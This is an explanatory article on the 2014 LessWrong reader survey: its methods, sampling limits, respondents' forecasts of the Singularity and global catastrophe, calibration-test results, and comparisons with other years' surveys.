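# The 2014 LessWrong Survey

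## How the 2014 survey was run and who answered it

The 2014 LessWrong survey was a voluntary online questionnaire for readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about human reasoning, its errors and the future of artificial intelligence. It drew 1,503 responses in October and November 2014. The organiser, Scott Alexander, who posted on the forum as Yvain, had already run surveys there in 2009 and from 2011 to 2013. The 2014 survey was his last. Much of the form covered standard topics such as age, country, job and politics. Alexander also asked how likely a global catastrophe was and when readers expected the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes very fast.

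Some of the survey questions assume knowledge of LessWrong's history. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Eliezer Yudkowsky started the site in February 2009, using his posts on an older blog, Overcoming Bias, as its initial material. The core of that material is the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think, and Yvain asked respondents how much of the Sequences they had read. Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial fan fiction that brought many readers to the forum.

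The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is Yudkowsky's organisation for research on safe advanced AI. *SSC Survey* (2014), a companion form that Yvain gave to readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, describes MIRI's mission as "mathematical research relevant to friendly self-improving artificial intelligence". The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning skills, which some members of the community attended.

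### From draft to data file

By 11 October 2014 Yvain had posted a draft of the survey and asked readers which questions were unclear, misleading, offensive or stupid, and whether the survey was too long. He also promised to add almost any question readers wanted to a bonus section at the end, if they supplied the exact wording and answer choices. This offer was already a tradition. *2013 Census/Survey* (2013), the previous year's call for changes, ruled out only questions that were illegal or "horribly offensive".

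Readers got several of the changes they asked for. One suggested that people give the year they joined the community rather than the number of years since, and the published results use calendar years. Another wanted a middle option between seeking new romantic partners and not seeking them, and 467 people chose it. Someone asked for "homemaker" in the list of occupations because the forum had at least one, and eight respondents were homemakers. But Yvain turned down a detailed question on drug use because he had tried one the year before and several people had objected to making respondents admit to crimes. One reader proposed an absurd question so that Yvain could estimate how many people were answering carelessly or jokingly, and subtract them. The published results include no such question.

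Four people filled in the draft of the survey, even though it had a heading in capitals telling them not to and the only answer to its first question was "Okay, I'll stop". Yvain did not count their responses.

In *2014 Less Wrong Census/Survey*, the post announcing the survey itself, Alexander (2014) addressed any reader who identified as a LessWronger, including people who only read and never wrote. The opening date is slightly uncertain. The post is dated 26 October 2014, but people were already commenting on it on the 25th. Yvain planned to close the form on 14 November and later counted 27 days of collection. Only three weeks separate 25 October from 14 November, so the form opened some days before the 25th, stayed open past its deadline, or both. Few responses were arriving by the end. Yvain's figures for the last full days are nineteen, six and four.

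The survey was a Google form with a main part, which Yvain estimated would take ten or fifteen minutes, followed by many "extra credit" questions. He asked people to write numbers as digits ("4", not "four") because he would be sorting the replies by computer. One unusual question asked for the digit ratio, the length of the index finger divided by that of the ring finger, which respondents had to measure from a scan or photocopy of their hand. Respondents could enter a draw for a small cash prize. By custom, anyone who commented that they had taken the survey also received upvotes, which raised their karma, the forum's running score for each user.

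Pressing Enter submitted the form even if it was unfinished, and several respondents reported sending in incomplete surveys by accident. Some of them then submitted a second one. A few of the 1,503 responses may therefore be incomplete or duplicates, though the comments suggest only a handful, too few to change any of the main figures.

Yvain posted *2014 Survey Results* on 5 January 2015 and thanked Ozy, who had done much of the number crunching. He released the raw data as a spreadsheet along with the tallies. He first removed 73 people who had asked for privacy, which should leave 1,430 rows. He also deleted the passwords people had set to claim the prize and cleaned up a very small number of entries. One respondent had worried beforehand that someone could be identified from their combined answers even with names removed. The form partly allowed for this by letting users with karma of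 15,000 or more enter 15,000. Releasing the data let other people check Yvain's arithmetic and run analyses he had not thought of.

### The respondents

The typical respondent was a young American man who worked with computers or was still studying. Of the 1,503 respondents, 87.2% gave their sex as male, 86.1% described themselves as white and non-Hispanic, and four in five were atheists. The mean age was 27.7 and the median was 26, with half of those who gave an age between 22 and 31. 54.7% of responses came from the United States, followed by the United Kingdom (7.7%), Canada (5.9%) and Australia (5.5%).

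Students made up 36.8% and employees of for-profit companies 32.7%. The largest field was practical computing, with 477 people (31.7%), while mathematics had 121. Only 42 people (2.8%) chose artificial intelligence, and probably not all of them were professionals, since the question on the companion form covered the area in which people "work or study" and so included students. Nearly all of the survey's answers about machine intelligence therefore came from interested outsiders, though many were technically trained (105 had a PhD in some subject).

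Politically, 38.9% of respondents called themselves social democrats, 27.7% liberals and 25.2% libertarians. The social democrat option had been labeled "Socialist" in earlier years. Yvain changed the label but kept the description beneath it, and by his account about eight percentage points' worth of liberals switched to it.

Most percentages in the results are calculated from all 1,503 respondents, including those who skipped the question, so the percentages for a question often add up to less than 100%. A few percentages do not match the counts, which are safer to use. For example, the results list the 1,317 people without children as 81.6%, but the correct figure is 87.6%.

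How closely these people were tied to LessWrong varied enormously:

| Use of the forum | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read only, no account | 528 | 35.1% |
| Had an account, never commented | 221 | 14.7% |
| Had posted a comment | 419 | 27.9% |
| Had posted in Discussion, the less formal section | 207 | 13.8% |
| Had posted in Main, the section for finished essays | 102 | 6.8% |

Half of the respondents had never written anything on the forum, and the median karma score was zero. When asked about the Sequences, 28.4% said they had read all or almost all of them, about 40% had read a quarter or less, and 106 people had not known the essays existed until they saw the question. About two thirds of respondents had never been to a meetup, and 109 (7.3%) had attended a CFAR workshop. At least three quarters of those who answered the question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or CFAR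 in the past year.

Many respondents were casual visitors to LessWrong, so the results do not represent only committed followers of Yudkowsky. About half of the respondents (757) had taken an earlier LessWrong survey, so the sample also included a substantial group of regulars.

### A census that nobody had to answer

The respondents selected themselves, and nobody knows what fraction of LessWrong's readers they were. Yvain called the survey a census, though a census tries to count everyone. A good opinion poll picks people at random from a list, so that each has a known chance of being chosen, but LessWrong had no list of its readers.

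The size of the sample does not help with this. If the 1,503 respondents had been a random draw, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1503)). That margin covers only random sampling error, which shrinks as more people answer. It does not include error from differences between the people who answer and the people who don't, which a larger sample does not reduce.

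The effect can be large. Suppose a forum has 1,000 regulars and 9,000 casual readers, and that half of the regulars but only 5% of the casual readers fill in a survey. Regulars would then be 500 of the 950 respondents, a majority, even though they are only a tenth of the forum.

The 2014 survey probably reached engaged readers more than casual ones. The announcement was posted in Main, and several people wrote that they hardly looked at Main any more and had nearly missed it. One came back to finish the form because of a friend's Facebook post. The karma reward mattered most to people who already had accounts. The true readership was therefore very likely even less attached to the site than the table suggests. It is harder to say whether it also held different views about AI, because that depends on whether people's attachment to the site is related to their opinions.

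Another survey from the same year shows how the choice of where to advertise a survey can skew its results. In May 2014 two volunteer groups, .impact and Charity Science, launched a survey of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. It reached 2,408 people, of whom 1,146 gave enough data to use and 813 counted themselves part of the movement. LessWrong advertised the survey on its main page, but Giving What We Can, a society of people who pledge part of their income to charity, did not email it to its members. LessWrong was among the top three places where respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism.

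One critic compared this to surveying Oxford's Christians through their churches, where the Catholic priest promotes the survey from the pulpit, the evangelical pastor declines to, and the organisers conclude that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic. The bias in the effective altruism survey affected the things it was meant to measure, such as where people lived and how many cared about AI risk. Nobody could tell how large the bias was, and the critic would not have been surprised to learn that LessWrong readers were over-represented by 5 or 10%, or by a factor of three. A surprising result was therefore hard to learn from, since it might only mean that the sample was more lopsided than anyone had guessed.

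The organisers had acknowledged using a convenience sample, and argued that no representative list of effective altruists existed to draw from. As a check, they also tried to survey a random sample of the movement's Facebook group, but around 80% of those they approached did not reply. Another commenter pointed out that the data could still give minimum counts, and the critic agreed. The critic also thought comparisons between groups would be more reliable than overall shares, because having too many LessWrong readers in the sample distorts the average, but those readers can still be compared with everyone else.

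The LessWrong survey is in a somewhat better position because it targeted the readers of one forum and advertised there, so it did not have to combine responses from rival communities. But the same advice applies. We can be confident that at least 400 or so people claimed to have read nearly all of the Sequences, but the figure of 28.4% is only a guess when applied to LessWrong's readers as a whole.

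### Skipped questions and thin air

Respondents also chose which questions to answer. An analyst known as JD, who helped to build the 2016 survey, examined which questions people had left blank in 2014. Whether people answered a question seemed to depend on how far down the form it came and how much trouble it was to answer. The most-skipped question asked for a favourite LessWrong post and a link to it. The second most-skipped asked for the respondent's digit ratio, which took a ruler and a scanner to measure.

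The number of answers in *2014 Survey Results* varies by question. Of the 1,503 respondents, 1,490 gave their age, 1,394 estimated the probability of global catastrophe, and 923 gave their income. For the date of the Singularity, 1,177 answered, so more than a fifth of respondents named no year. The average IQ of 138 is based on the 472 people, fewer than a third of the total, who reported a score they said came from a professional test. People with high scores have more reason to report them, so the average for all respondents could well be lower.

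Hasty answers are harder to spot than blank ones. While the draft was open for comment, one reader warned that the form was too long for people to think about every question, and that those with limited patience would guess their test scores from memory and make up probabilities. Yvain seems to have had some sympathy with this, since his announcement called the survey "a mess" that needed serious shortening. A number of respondents said it was quicker and more fun than they had expected, but the warning was fair. One respondent thought it meaningless to ask for the probability of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and entered 0, which counts in the average exactly like a 0 from someone certain that the theory is false.

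## What respondents said about the Singularity and global catastrophe

Three questions on the 2014 form were about the far future: when the Singularity would come, how likely a global catastrophe was, and which kind of catastrophe was most likely. Yvain published the answers without the questions. The omission matters most for the probability of catastrophe, because it is easy to misread what the median answer of 80% refers to.

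The exact wording of the 2014 questions is unconfirmed, but the surveys from neighboring years are a good guide. Yvain was reluctant to change old questions because he wanted to compare results across years. His first version of the 2013 survey was identical to the 2012 one, and he described the 2014 draft as much the same as the previous year's survey.

### The year of the Singularity

The question on the 2011 form was, "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" Respondents had to give the year that they thought the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, and to leave the space blank if they thought it would never happen. In 2014, 1,177 people gave a usable year. The median was 2090. A quarter answered 2060 or earlier, and a quarter 2150 or later.

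The mean predicted year for the Singularity was 2143, but Yvain warned in *2014 Survey Results* that the mean was "almost entirely dependent on which stupid responses we choose to delete as outliers". One person in 2009 answered 100,000, and adding that answer to the 1,177 from 2014 would raise the mean by 83 years. The 2012 data included an answer of 2,147,483,647, the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold, which would push the 2014 mean past the year 1,800,000. Either answer would barely change the median, because it would count as only one more response above the middle. Even after Yvain's deletions, the mean was 53 years later than the median and close to the upper quartile, so it's a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought.

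The 2011 instructions also had an ambiguity that bothered several people. It was unclear whether someone who saw a fair chance that the Singularity would never happen should give the year by which it was 50% likely to have happened, or the year by which it was 50% likely to have happened assuming it happens at all. One reader calculated an answer of about 7000 under the first interpretation and 3011 under the second. Another thought a Singularity was slightly less than 50% likely ever to happen, so no year would satisfy the first interpretation, but leaving the question blank seemed to express far too much certainty that it would never happen.

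Yvain promised in 2012 to fix the question. According to one reader, the form from then on made clear that it wanted a median year assuming a Singularity ever happens. If the 2014 form kept this version, as seems likely, a respondent's answer doesn't show how likely they thought a Singularity was by that year. Someone who is 80% sure that there will be a Singularity and answers 2090 gives a 40% chance of one by 2090, a 40% chance of a later one, and a 20% chance that it never comes. Someone who is only 30% sure could also answer 2090, but would be giving it a 15% chance by that date.

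The question asked for a year on the assumption that a Singularity would happen, so a respondent who was certain of one and a respondent who doubted it look identical in the data if they named the same year. The published results include no question on how likely a Singularity was, so nobody can convert the median of 2090 into a probability. Anyone with doubts was giving less than even odds of a Singularity by the year they named, and the median would mean even odds by 2090 only if all the respondents were certain that one was coming. The assumption also sets aside the possibility that civilisation collapses first, so a respondent who thought a nuclear war would probably end technological progress could still answer 2060.

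The survey has no usable Singularity year for 326 people and no usable probability of catastrophe for 109. Some of the difference must come from people who thought a Singularity too unlikely to date, and some from deleted outliers, so it is only a rough guide to how many people doubted a Singularity would happen.

Others objected to the concept. In the discussion of *2013 Census/Survey*, one reader complained that "Singularity" had too many definitions and suggested asking about something specific, such as strong AI (roughly, machines with human-level general intelligence) or a sudden intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Another noted that the question assumed the Singularity hadn't already happened, and someone replied that people should use the site's standard definition. The first complaint was fair, because a person might expect human-level machines in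 2050 and an intelligence explosion in 2100, but the form accepted only one year.

### Did the number 2100 influence the answers?

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. A reader of the 2011 form commented that the catastrophe question mentioned the year 2100 before respondents had to estimate the date of the Singularity. Another respondent read this comment before taking the survey and was sure that LessWrong readers would not be affected, but entered 2100 after trying to think of 2090, 2110 and 1776 instead.

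Yvain changed the order of the questions after the first 104 responses. He later compared the answers from before and after the change using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. In *2011 Survey Results* he reported that the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce.

This is only weak evidence that anchoring was harmless. At most 104 people had answered the original version. If the 2011 answers were as scattered as the 2014 ones, which had a standard deviation of 357 years after cleaning, the two averages would have had to differ by about 70 years for the difference to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed a shift of ten or twenty years.

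Averages are also a bad way to look for this kind of anchoring. Someone inclined to say 2050 and someone inclined to say 2150 would both move towards 2100, which would narrow the spread of answers but leave the average unchanged. A better test would have compared how many people answered within, say, ten years of 2100 under each version.

### An 80% chance of what?

Yvain listed the answers on catastrophe under the label "P Global Catastrophic Risk". From 1,394 people, the mean was 72.14%, the median was 80%, and the quartiles were 55% and 90%. These figures are almost certainly estimates of the chance of avoiding a global catastrophe, although the label suggests the chance of one happening. If so, at least half of respondents put the chance of avoiding one at 80% or higher.

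In other years the survey asked for the chance that humanity would avoid a catastrophe. *2011 Survey Results* describes the item as humanity reaching 2100 "without a catastrophe killing >90% of us", and the LessWrong census still included a similar question in the 2020s. The median answer in 2011 was also 80%, with quartiles of 50% and 90%. If Yvain had reversed the question by 2014 and readers' views had stayed the same, the typical answer should have dropped to around 20%. Otherwise, readers would have to have become drastically more frightened in three years and, by coincidence, given almost the same figures.

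The confusion comes from the label, which one respondent had already objected to in 2011. The respondent pointed out that "p(xrisk)", short for the probability of existential risk, ought to be "p(NOT xrisk)", and worried that people in a hurry would misread the question. The label may even have misled Yvain. He found it weird that people who agreed with MIRI's mission tended to give lower figures for catastrophic risk in 2014, but this would be expected if the figures were chances of survival.

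The 2014 wording is unconfirmed, but the median respondent probably saw a 20% risk of global catastrophe by 2100. On that reading, the mean was about 28%. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 45% or more. Spread evenly over the 86 years from 2014 to 2100, a 20% risk is about a quarter of one percent per year. The threshold for a catastrophe was so high that a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not have counted.

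The true average was probably somewhat below 28%, because the most likely mistakes exaggerate the risk. The question asked for the chance of survival, so a respondent who went by the label and wrote 10 to mean a 10% risk would be recorded as expecting a 90% risk. If one person in twenty did this, it would add about four percentage points to the average. Others may have answered with fractions. The draft told people to use a scale from 0 to 100, but a reader who studied the calibration questions found that some respondents seemed to have written 0.99 or 1 when they meant near certainty. Anyone who wrote 0.9 here for a 90% chance of survival would be recorded as giving survival less than a 1% chance. The median of 20% is much less sensitive to either mistake.

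### The likeliest catastrophe

The third question asked people to pick the kind of catastrophe they thought likeliest. It probably used the same threshold, since a reader of the 2013 draft had objected to the phrase "Greater than 90% of humanity" as awkward English. The 2014 answers were:

| Likeliest catastrophe | People | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic | 310 | 20.6% |
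| Unfriendly AI | 244 | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 239 | 15.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 218 | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 151 | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 113 | 7.5% |
| Asteroid strike | 64 | 4.3% |
| Nanotechnology or "grey goo" | 47 | 3.1% |

Unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, and grey goo is a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. The other 117 people skipped the question or wrote in something else. Yvain's favourite write-in answers included ennui, Friendly AI and the blogging site Tumblr.

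No single danger came close to a majority. Natural and bioengineered pandemics together received 423 votes, or 28.1%, while AI and nuclear war were five votes apart. AI's 16.2% is strikingly low for a forum whose founder had built an institute around the danger of unfriendly AI.

The 16.2% is the share of respondents who picked unfriendly AI as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, not the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Suppose 100 people each see a 20% risk of global catastrophe, made up of 7% for a bioengineered pandemic, 6% for unfriendly AI, and 7% for other dangers, none above 3%. All 100 would pick the pandemic, so the survey would show 0% for AI, even though each of them thinks there is a 6% chance that AI will kill nearly everybody. If 100 people instead saw a total risk of only 1%, most of it from AI, the survey would show 100% for AI.

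Multiplying the share who chose AI by the average risk of catastrophe doesn't solve this, because the form didn't ask people to divide their risk among the options. In 2013 one respondent wanted to tick several catastrophes instead of choosing one. Yvain replied that he couldn't do checkboxes because Google's forms put all of a person's ticks into a single cell, and he didn't know how to make his statistics program separate them. Checkboxes would have shown how many people took AI seriously as a danger without ranking it first, but not how likely they thought it was.

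The 2100 deadline also makes respondents less likely to choose AI in this ranking. A quarter of the respondents who gave a date for the Singularity put it at 2150 or later. Someone in that group could believe that unfriendly AI was the greatest danger humanity would ever face and still name nuclear war or a pandemic as the most likely disaster this century.

### MIRI and the neglected pandemics

Respondents viewed work on AI safety much more favourably than the vote on catastrophes might suggest. They were asked to rate two statements about MIRI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Judging by the closely related *SSC Survey*, the first was that MIRI's mission "is very important", and the second was that MIRI is "a well-run organization that pursues its goals effectively", whether or not the respondent shared those goals.

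Respondents rated the importance of MIRI's mission at 3.90 on average, with a median of 4 (1,412 answers). They rated its effectiveness at 3.23, with a median of 3, the middle of the scale (1,336 answers). At least half of those who answered thought the mission was very important, but the typical respondent had no strong view of how well MIRI was pursuing it. Many people probably chose 3 because the companion form had no "don't know" option. Casual readers in particular could hardly have known much about how MIRI was run.

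A person can consistently call AI research very important and still think a pandemic is the most likely catastrophe. But one commenter on the results thought the community had its priorities wrong, writing that pandemics had now come first three years in a row and LessWrong had made almost no effort to prevent them. The commenter resolved to do more that year than comment on the problem again. Someone else joked that the solution was to increase the other risks, and that everyone should start making more AIs.

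The survey's figures on donations give the complaint some support. Respondents reported giving an average of $512 to MIRI or CFAR and $63 to other organisations working on existential risk. In total, that is about $517,000 for MIRI and CFAR and $61,000 for the others, which covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and everything else. A few large donors gave most of this money, so the averages are a poor guide to the typical reader, who gave nothing in either category. The $517,000 also includes gifts to CFAR, so not all of it was for work on AI.

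The main reply was about where extra effort does the most good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had looked into pandemic preparedness, and the person replying had the impression that the United States alone spent around $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on risks from AI. They argued that even if pandemics were the largest risk, a typical LessWrong reader had no special talent for the work and could add very little. They thought it was better to leave pandemics to the World Health Organization and work on risks that others were ignoring.

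Suppose, for example, that governments spend $6 billion a year against a danger that has a 10% chance of happening, and $10 million against one that has a 3% chance. Another million dollars would increase the larger budget by less than 0.02% and the smaller one by 10%. If the best projects get funded first, the extra million will probably achieve more against the less likely danger.

The argument is good, but it depends on what the $6 billion buys, and nobody in the exchange broke the figure down. Money for hospitals and flu vaccines may do little to stop an engineered disease that could kill nine people in ten, which is the danger respondents ranked first. Work on that problem could be badly neglected even if the total biosecurity budget is large.

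Another commenter answered that "Money can be donated", which addresses the point about talent, since a programmer can pay an epidemiologist, but not the point about neglect. Someone else suggested that effective altruists were already reducing the risk by fighting poverty and disease, because AIDS and Ebola might never have spread among humans if certain poor regions had had better medical services. The original commenter agreed that this helped but thought it was slow and indirect, and expected there were faster ways to make a pandemic less likely.

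## What the calibration test and the correlations show

The 2014 survey tested how well respondents could judge their own knowledge. Yvain set ten factual questions, and respondents estimated the probability that each of their answers was right. A person is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often they are right, so that about 70% of the answers they rate 70% likely to be right are correct. Someone who knows very little can still be well calibrated if they give suitably low probabilities.

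The questions covered the largest bone in the body, President Obama's birth state, the site of the battle of Trafalgar, the Norse god called the All-Father, a Nobel Prize in quantum physics, the densest planet, the biblical husband of Rachel and Leah, the "powerhouse of the cell", the fourth most populous country, and the best-selling computer game. At least one was faulty as printed in *2014 Survey Results*, which gives Heisenberg as the winner of the 1936 Nobel Prize, though his prize was for 1932.

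Yvain thought the calibration results were horrible. On individual questions, he found people far too unsure of the easy answers and far too sure of the hard ones. For example, when question 10 asked for the best-selling computer game (Minecraft), people who were 50% sure were right 13% of the time, and people who were 100% sure were right 44% of the time. Yvain also gave each respondent a calibration score, which did not correlate with IQ, karma or results on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Veterans of the site did no better than newcomers. He believed that even a little training improves calibration quickly, so he concluded that most readers were neglecting "the very basics of rationality".

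### Easy questions and hard questions

One commenter replied that even well-calibrated people would produce the pattern Yvain had found. Suppose 100 people take a ten-question quiz. Each question has an obvious answer, which everybody gives with 70% confidence, and the obvious answer is right on seven questions and wrong on three. Everyone is right 70% of the time, so everyone is perfectly calibrated. But if we graph each question separately, everybody looks underconfident on the seven they got right and wildly overconfident on the three they got wrong. We only know which questions were hard because we have seen how many people got them wrong, information the quiz-takers didn't have.

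The reply explains much of the pattern, but not the errors of people who were 100% sure. A perfectly calibrated person is never wrong at 100%, however we sort the questions. According to the form, though, an answer of 100 would count as slightly less than certain, which allows for an occasional mistake, and the mistakes could cluster on one tricky question. There also can't have been many of these people. Only about 7% of respondents got question 10 right, so at most about 16% can have been certain of their answer (7 ÷ 0.44).

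Several people blamed the wording of question 10. If "computer game" includes games on consoles and phones, Tetris is arguably the best-selling one. One respondent chose Minesweeper because it came with Windows. Another had recently read a list of best-selling video games and gave the top entry with high confidence, without noticing that "computer game" might have a narrower meaning.

Others answered that a good forecaster should allow for having misunderstood a question. That's true, but people don't know which question they have misunderstood, so they have to lower their confidence a little on all ten. If most people misread the same question, they will look overconfident on that one and underconfident on the other nine, which is the sorting problem again.

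### Pooling the answers

A commenter reanalysed the public data with all ten questions together. They removed people who had skipped part of the test or seemed to have misunderstood its format, which left 1,141 respondents.

They first calculated an overconfidence score. Adding up a person's ten probabilities gives the number of questions they expected to get right, and subtracting the number they got right gives the score. On average, people expected 4.79 correct answers and got 4.40, an overconfidence of 0.39 questions, or about four percentage points per answer. This score can miss serious errors. Someone who gave 99% to five wrong answers and 1% to five right ones would expect five correct answers and get five, so their score would be zero, indicating no overconfidence.

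The commenter's other measure would identify that person. They plotted all 11,410 answers, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and 100 (right) or 0 (wrong) on the vertical axis, and fitted a straight line. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.91, so answers given with 10 points more confidence were, on average, 9.1 points more likely to be right. Because a line fitted this way always passes through the averages, we can calculate that it puts accuracy at about 46% for answers given at 50% confidence and about 82% for those given at 90%. The real pattern may bend away from the line at the extremes, but on the whole this is mild overconfidence. The commenter's impression was that published studies usually find more, though they had no figures to hand.

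The commenter accepted misspellings such as "femer", "Hawii" and "Mitochondira", as well as "Wotan", the German name for Odin. Marking such answers wrong would have raised average overconfidence from 0.39 to 0.54, even though these respondents knew the answers. Respondents outside the United States gained the most from this leniency, probably because many were not native English speakers.

The commenter also compared groups within the community:

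| Group | People | Overconfidence (questions out of ten) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Had read all of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 753 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Active in person | 171 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Had read the Sequences | 357 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Had attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| High test scores | 260 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Karma of 1,000 or more | 127 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

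Every group did better than the full sample on both measures, which goes against Yvain's claim that veterans were no better than newcomers. But the differences are small, and the commenter ran no significance tests on the slopes. If individual overconfidence scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 questions, which is a guess, the average for 91 CFAR attenders would have a standard error of about 0.16, so their advantage of 0.24 could easily be luck.

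The evidence for a link with involvement in general is somewhat better. The commenter gave people a point for each of nine signs of involvement, such as high karma or regular meetup attendance, and people with more points were less overconfident. The correlation was significant at the 1% level but tiny, at -0.085. It also can't show that LessWrong or CFAR taught anyone calibration, because people who already cared about the skill may have been more likely to get involved.

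The computer game question alone could also account for most of the remaining overconfidence. Without it, the high-karma group's overconfidence was within 0.01 of zero.

### A false link with quantum physics

Yvain reported that calibration correlated with belief in many worlds, the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. He withdrew the finding after a reader showed that it came from people who had entered fractions instead of percentages.

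The reader scored each answer by taking the base-10 logarithm of the probability the person gave to what turned out to be true. A probability of 100% scores 0, 10% scores -1, and 1% scores -2. The worst scorer had about -18 despite getting nine of the ten questions right. They had apparently written 1 or 0.99 to mean near certainty, but these were scored as 1% and 0.99%, so they lost about two points for each right answer.

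These people would have answered the many-worlds question the same way, so even firm believers in the theory would have been recorded as extreme sceptics with terrible calibration. A few such people were enough to create a correlation across the whole sample. When the reader dropped the 30 lowest scorers, the correlation reversed, and better scores went with slightly less belief in many worlds.

The same mistake could affect any correlation between two probability questions. People who gave higher numbers on the catastrophe question also tended to give higher numbers on the global warming question, with a correlation of 0.096. But if just one respondent in a hundred wrote fractions for both, and everyone else's answers to the two questions were unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.09. The published figure may therefore not reflect people's views on either subject at all.

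### Catastrophe, MIRI and the Sequences

A correlation runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of answers have no straight-line relationship. *2014 Survey Results* lists well over a hundred of them. These are the ones that bear most directly on AI and catastrophe:

| Pair of answers | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of MIRI's mission and extreme life extension | 0.293 | 1,351 |
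| Importance of MIRI's mission and many worlds | 0.263 | 1,233 |
| Importance of MIRI's mission and cryonics | 0.223 | 1,360 |
| Importance of MIRI's mission and living in a simulation | 0.188 | 1,290 |
| Catastrophe answer and importance of MIRI's mission | -0.174 | 1,359 |
| Catastrophe answer and donations to MIRI and CFAR | -0.132 | 982 |
| Catastrophe answer and extreme life extension | -0.132 | 1,373 |
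| Catastrophe answer and many worlds | -0.114 | 1,243 |

Extreme life extension here means someone alive today reaching the age of 1,000. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

Yvain thought he could see an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor in the data, because the same people tended to believe in many worlds, cryonics, atheism, the simulation hypothesis, life extension and MIRI. He had not tested this formally, and suggested that someone who knew statistics should run a factor analysis, which checks whether a few underlying traits can account for many correlations. A reader asked how closely the factor matched whether people had read the Sequences. That would have been a good check on the name, since people who are enthusiastic about future technology might hold most of these beliefs without having read Yudkowsky.

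Answers to the catastrophe question correlated negatively with most of these views, which Yvain found weird. But the negative correlations with MIRI's mission and with donations make sense if the answers were chances of survival, so they are modest evidence for that reading of the question.

People who expected very long lives gave humanity worse odds of survival. Other things being equal, they should have given better odds, since nobody can live to 1,000 if a catastrophe kills them first. Perhaps people who expect very powerful technology think it could either cure ageing or kill nearly everyone, and this belief affects their answers more than the logical connection does. The survey has no question that would test this.

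All of these relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight line can predict from the other. For the catastrophe answer, support for MIRI's mission predicts 3% of the variation and donations predict less than 2%. Each extra point of agreement that MIRI's mission was important went with an estimate of humanity's chance of survival about four percentage points lower, so someone who strongly agreed would on average give an estimate about eight points lower than someone in the middle of the scale. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of individual answers, which was nearly 26 points.

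Another problem is the number of pairs tested in this part of the results, which Yvain called "Fishing Expeditions". The results give averages for 43 numerical questions, which make 903 possible pairs. If no pair were related and Yvain tested them all at the usual 5% level, he would expect about 45 "significant" correlations by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With samples of this size, a correlation then has to be about four standard errors from zero to count as significant.

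The correlation between the catastrophe answer and MIRI's mission passes easily, at more than six standard errors. The one with donations only just passes, at slightly over four, and the calculation is less trustworthy because a few large donors gave most of the money and could have produced much of the correlation. Using the logarithm of the donations would have reduced those donors' influence. A reader who plotted the logarithms of the nonzero charitable donations found them close to a normal distribution.

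The year of the Singularity appears in only one correlation on the list. Respondents who gave the supernatural a higher probability tended to name later years (0.131). This may also depend on a few extreme answers, since the dates were so spread out. The list includes correlations as weak as about 0.1 but none between the Singularity date and support for MIRI, so there is no sign that MIRI's supporters expected the Singularity much sooner than other respondents.

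### From trivia to the next century

The calibration test gives us some reason to take the respondents' probabilities seriously. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, by nearly as much as it should have. Most of them could evidently use a percentage to express how sure they were. If accuracy had barely risen with confidence, the 80% median on catastrophe would hardly be worth discussing.

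The trivia results don't show whether the respondents' forecasts were good. The pooled results look respectable partly because errors on different questions cancelled out. People were too confident about the densest planet (35% confidence on average, 18% correct) and not confident enough about Odin (75% confidence on average, 87% correct). The catastrophe question concerns a single event, so errors can't cancel in this way. If the respondents had all read the same misleading arguments, they could all be wrong in the same direction, and asking another thousand of them wouldn't help. One commenter made a similar point about Minecraft, saying that someone who had stopped playing games when Starcraft was popular might reason well from the evidence they had and still be confidently wrong.

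Calibration in one field may also transfer poorly to another. A commenter who had done some calibration training thought that it transferred, but less than Yvain seemed to assume. Nobody in 2014 had seen the outcome of an eighty-year forecast they had made, so they could not adjust the way trivia players can after checking their answers.

The Singularity question resembled the calibration test even less, because it asked for a median year instead of a probability. Yvain could have tested that skill by asking for median estimates of many known dates and checking whether about half of the true dates came later. Even people who passed would have had to decide what "Singularity" meant, and that word was at least as easy to misunderstand as "computer game".

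## The 2014 results beside earlier and later surveys

LessWrong readers' answers about AI and catastrophe changed little between 2011 and 2016, then shifted a long way by 2023. The main figures are:

| Survey | Responses | Median Singularity year | Years away | Chose unfriendly AI as likeliest catastrophe | Median chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | 58 | – | – |
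| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 69 | 16.5% | 80% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – | – | 13.5% | 80% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 | 76 | 14.2% | 80% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 76 | 16.2% | 80% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 2080 | 64 | 17.2% | 80% |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 17 | – | 65% |

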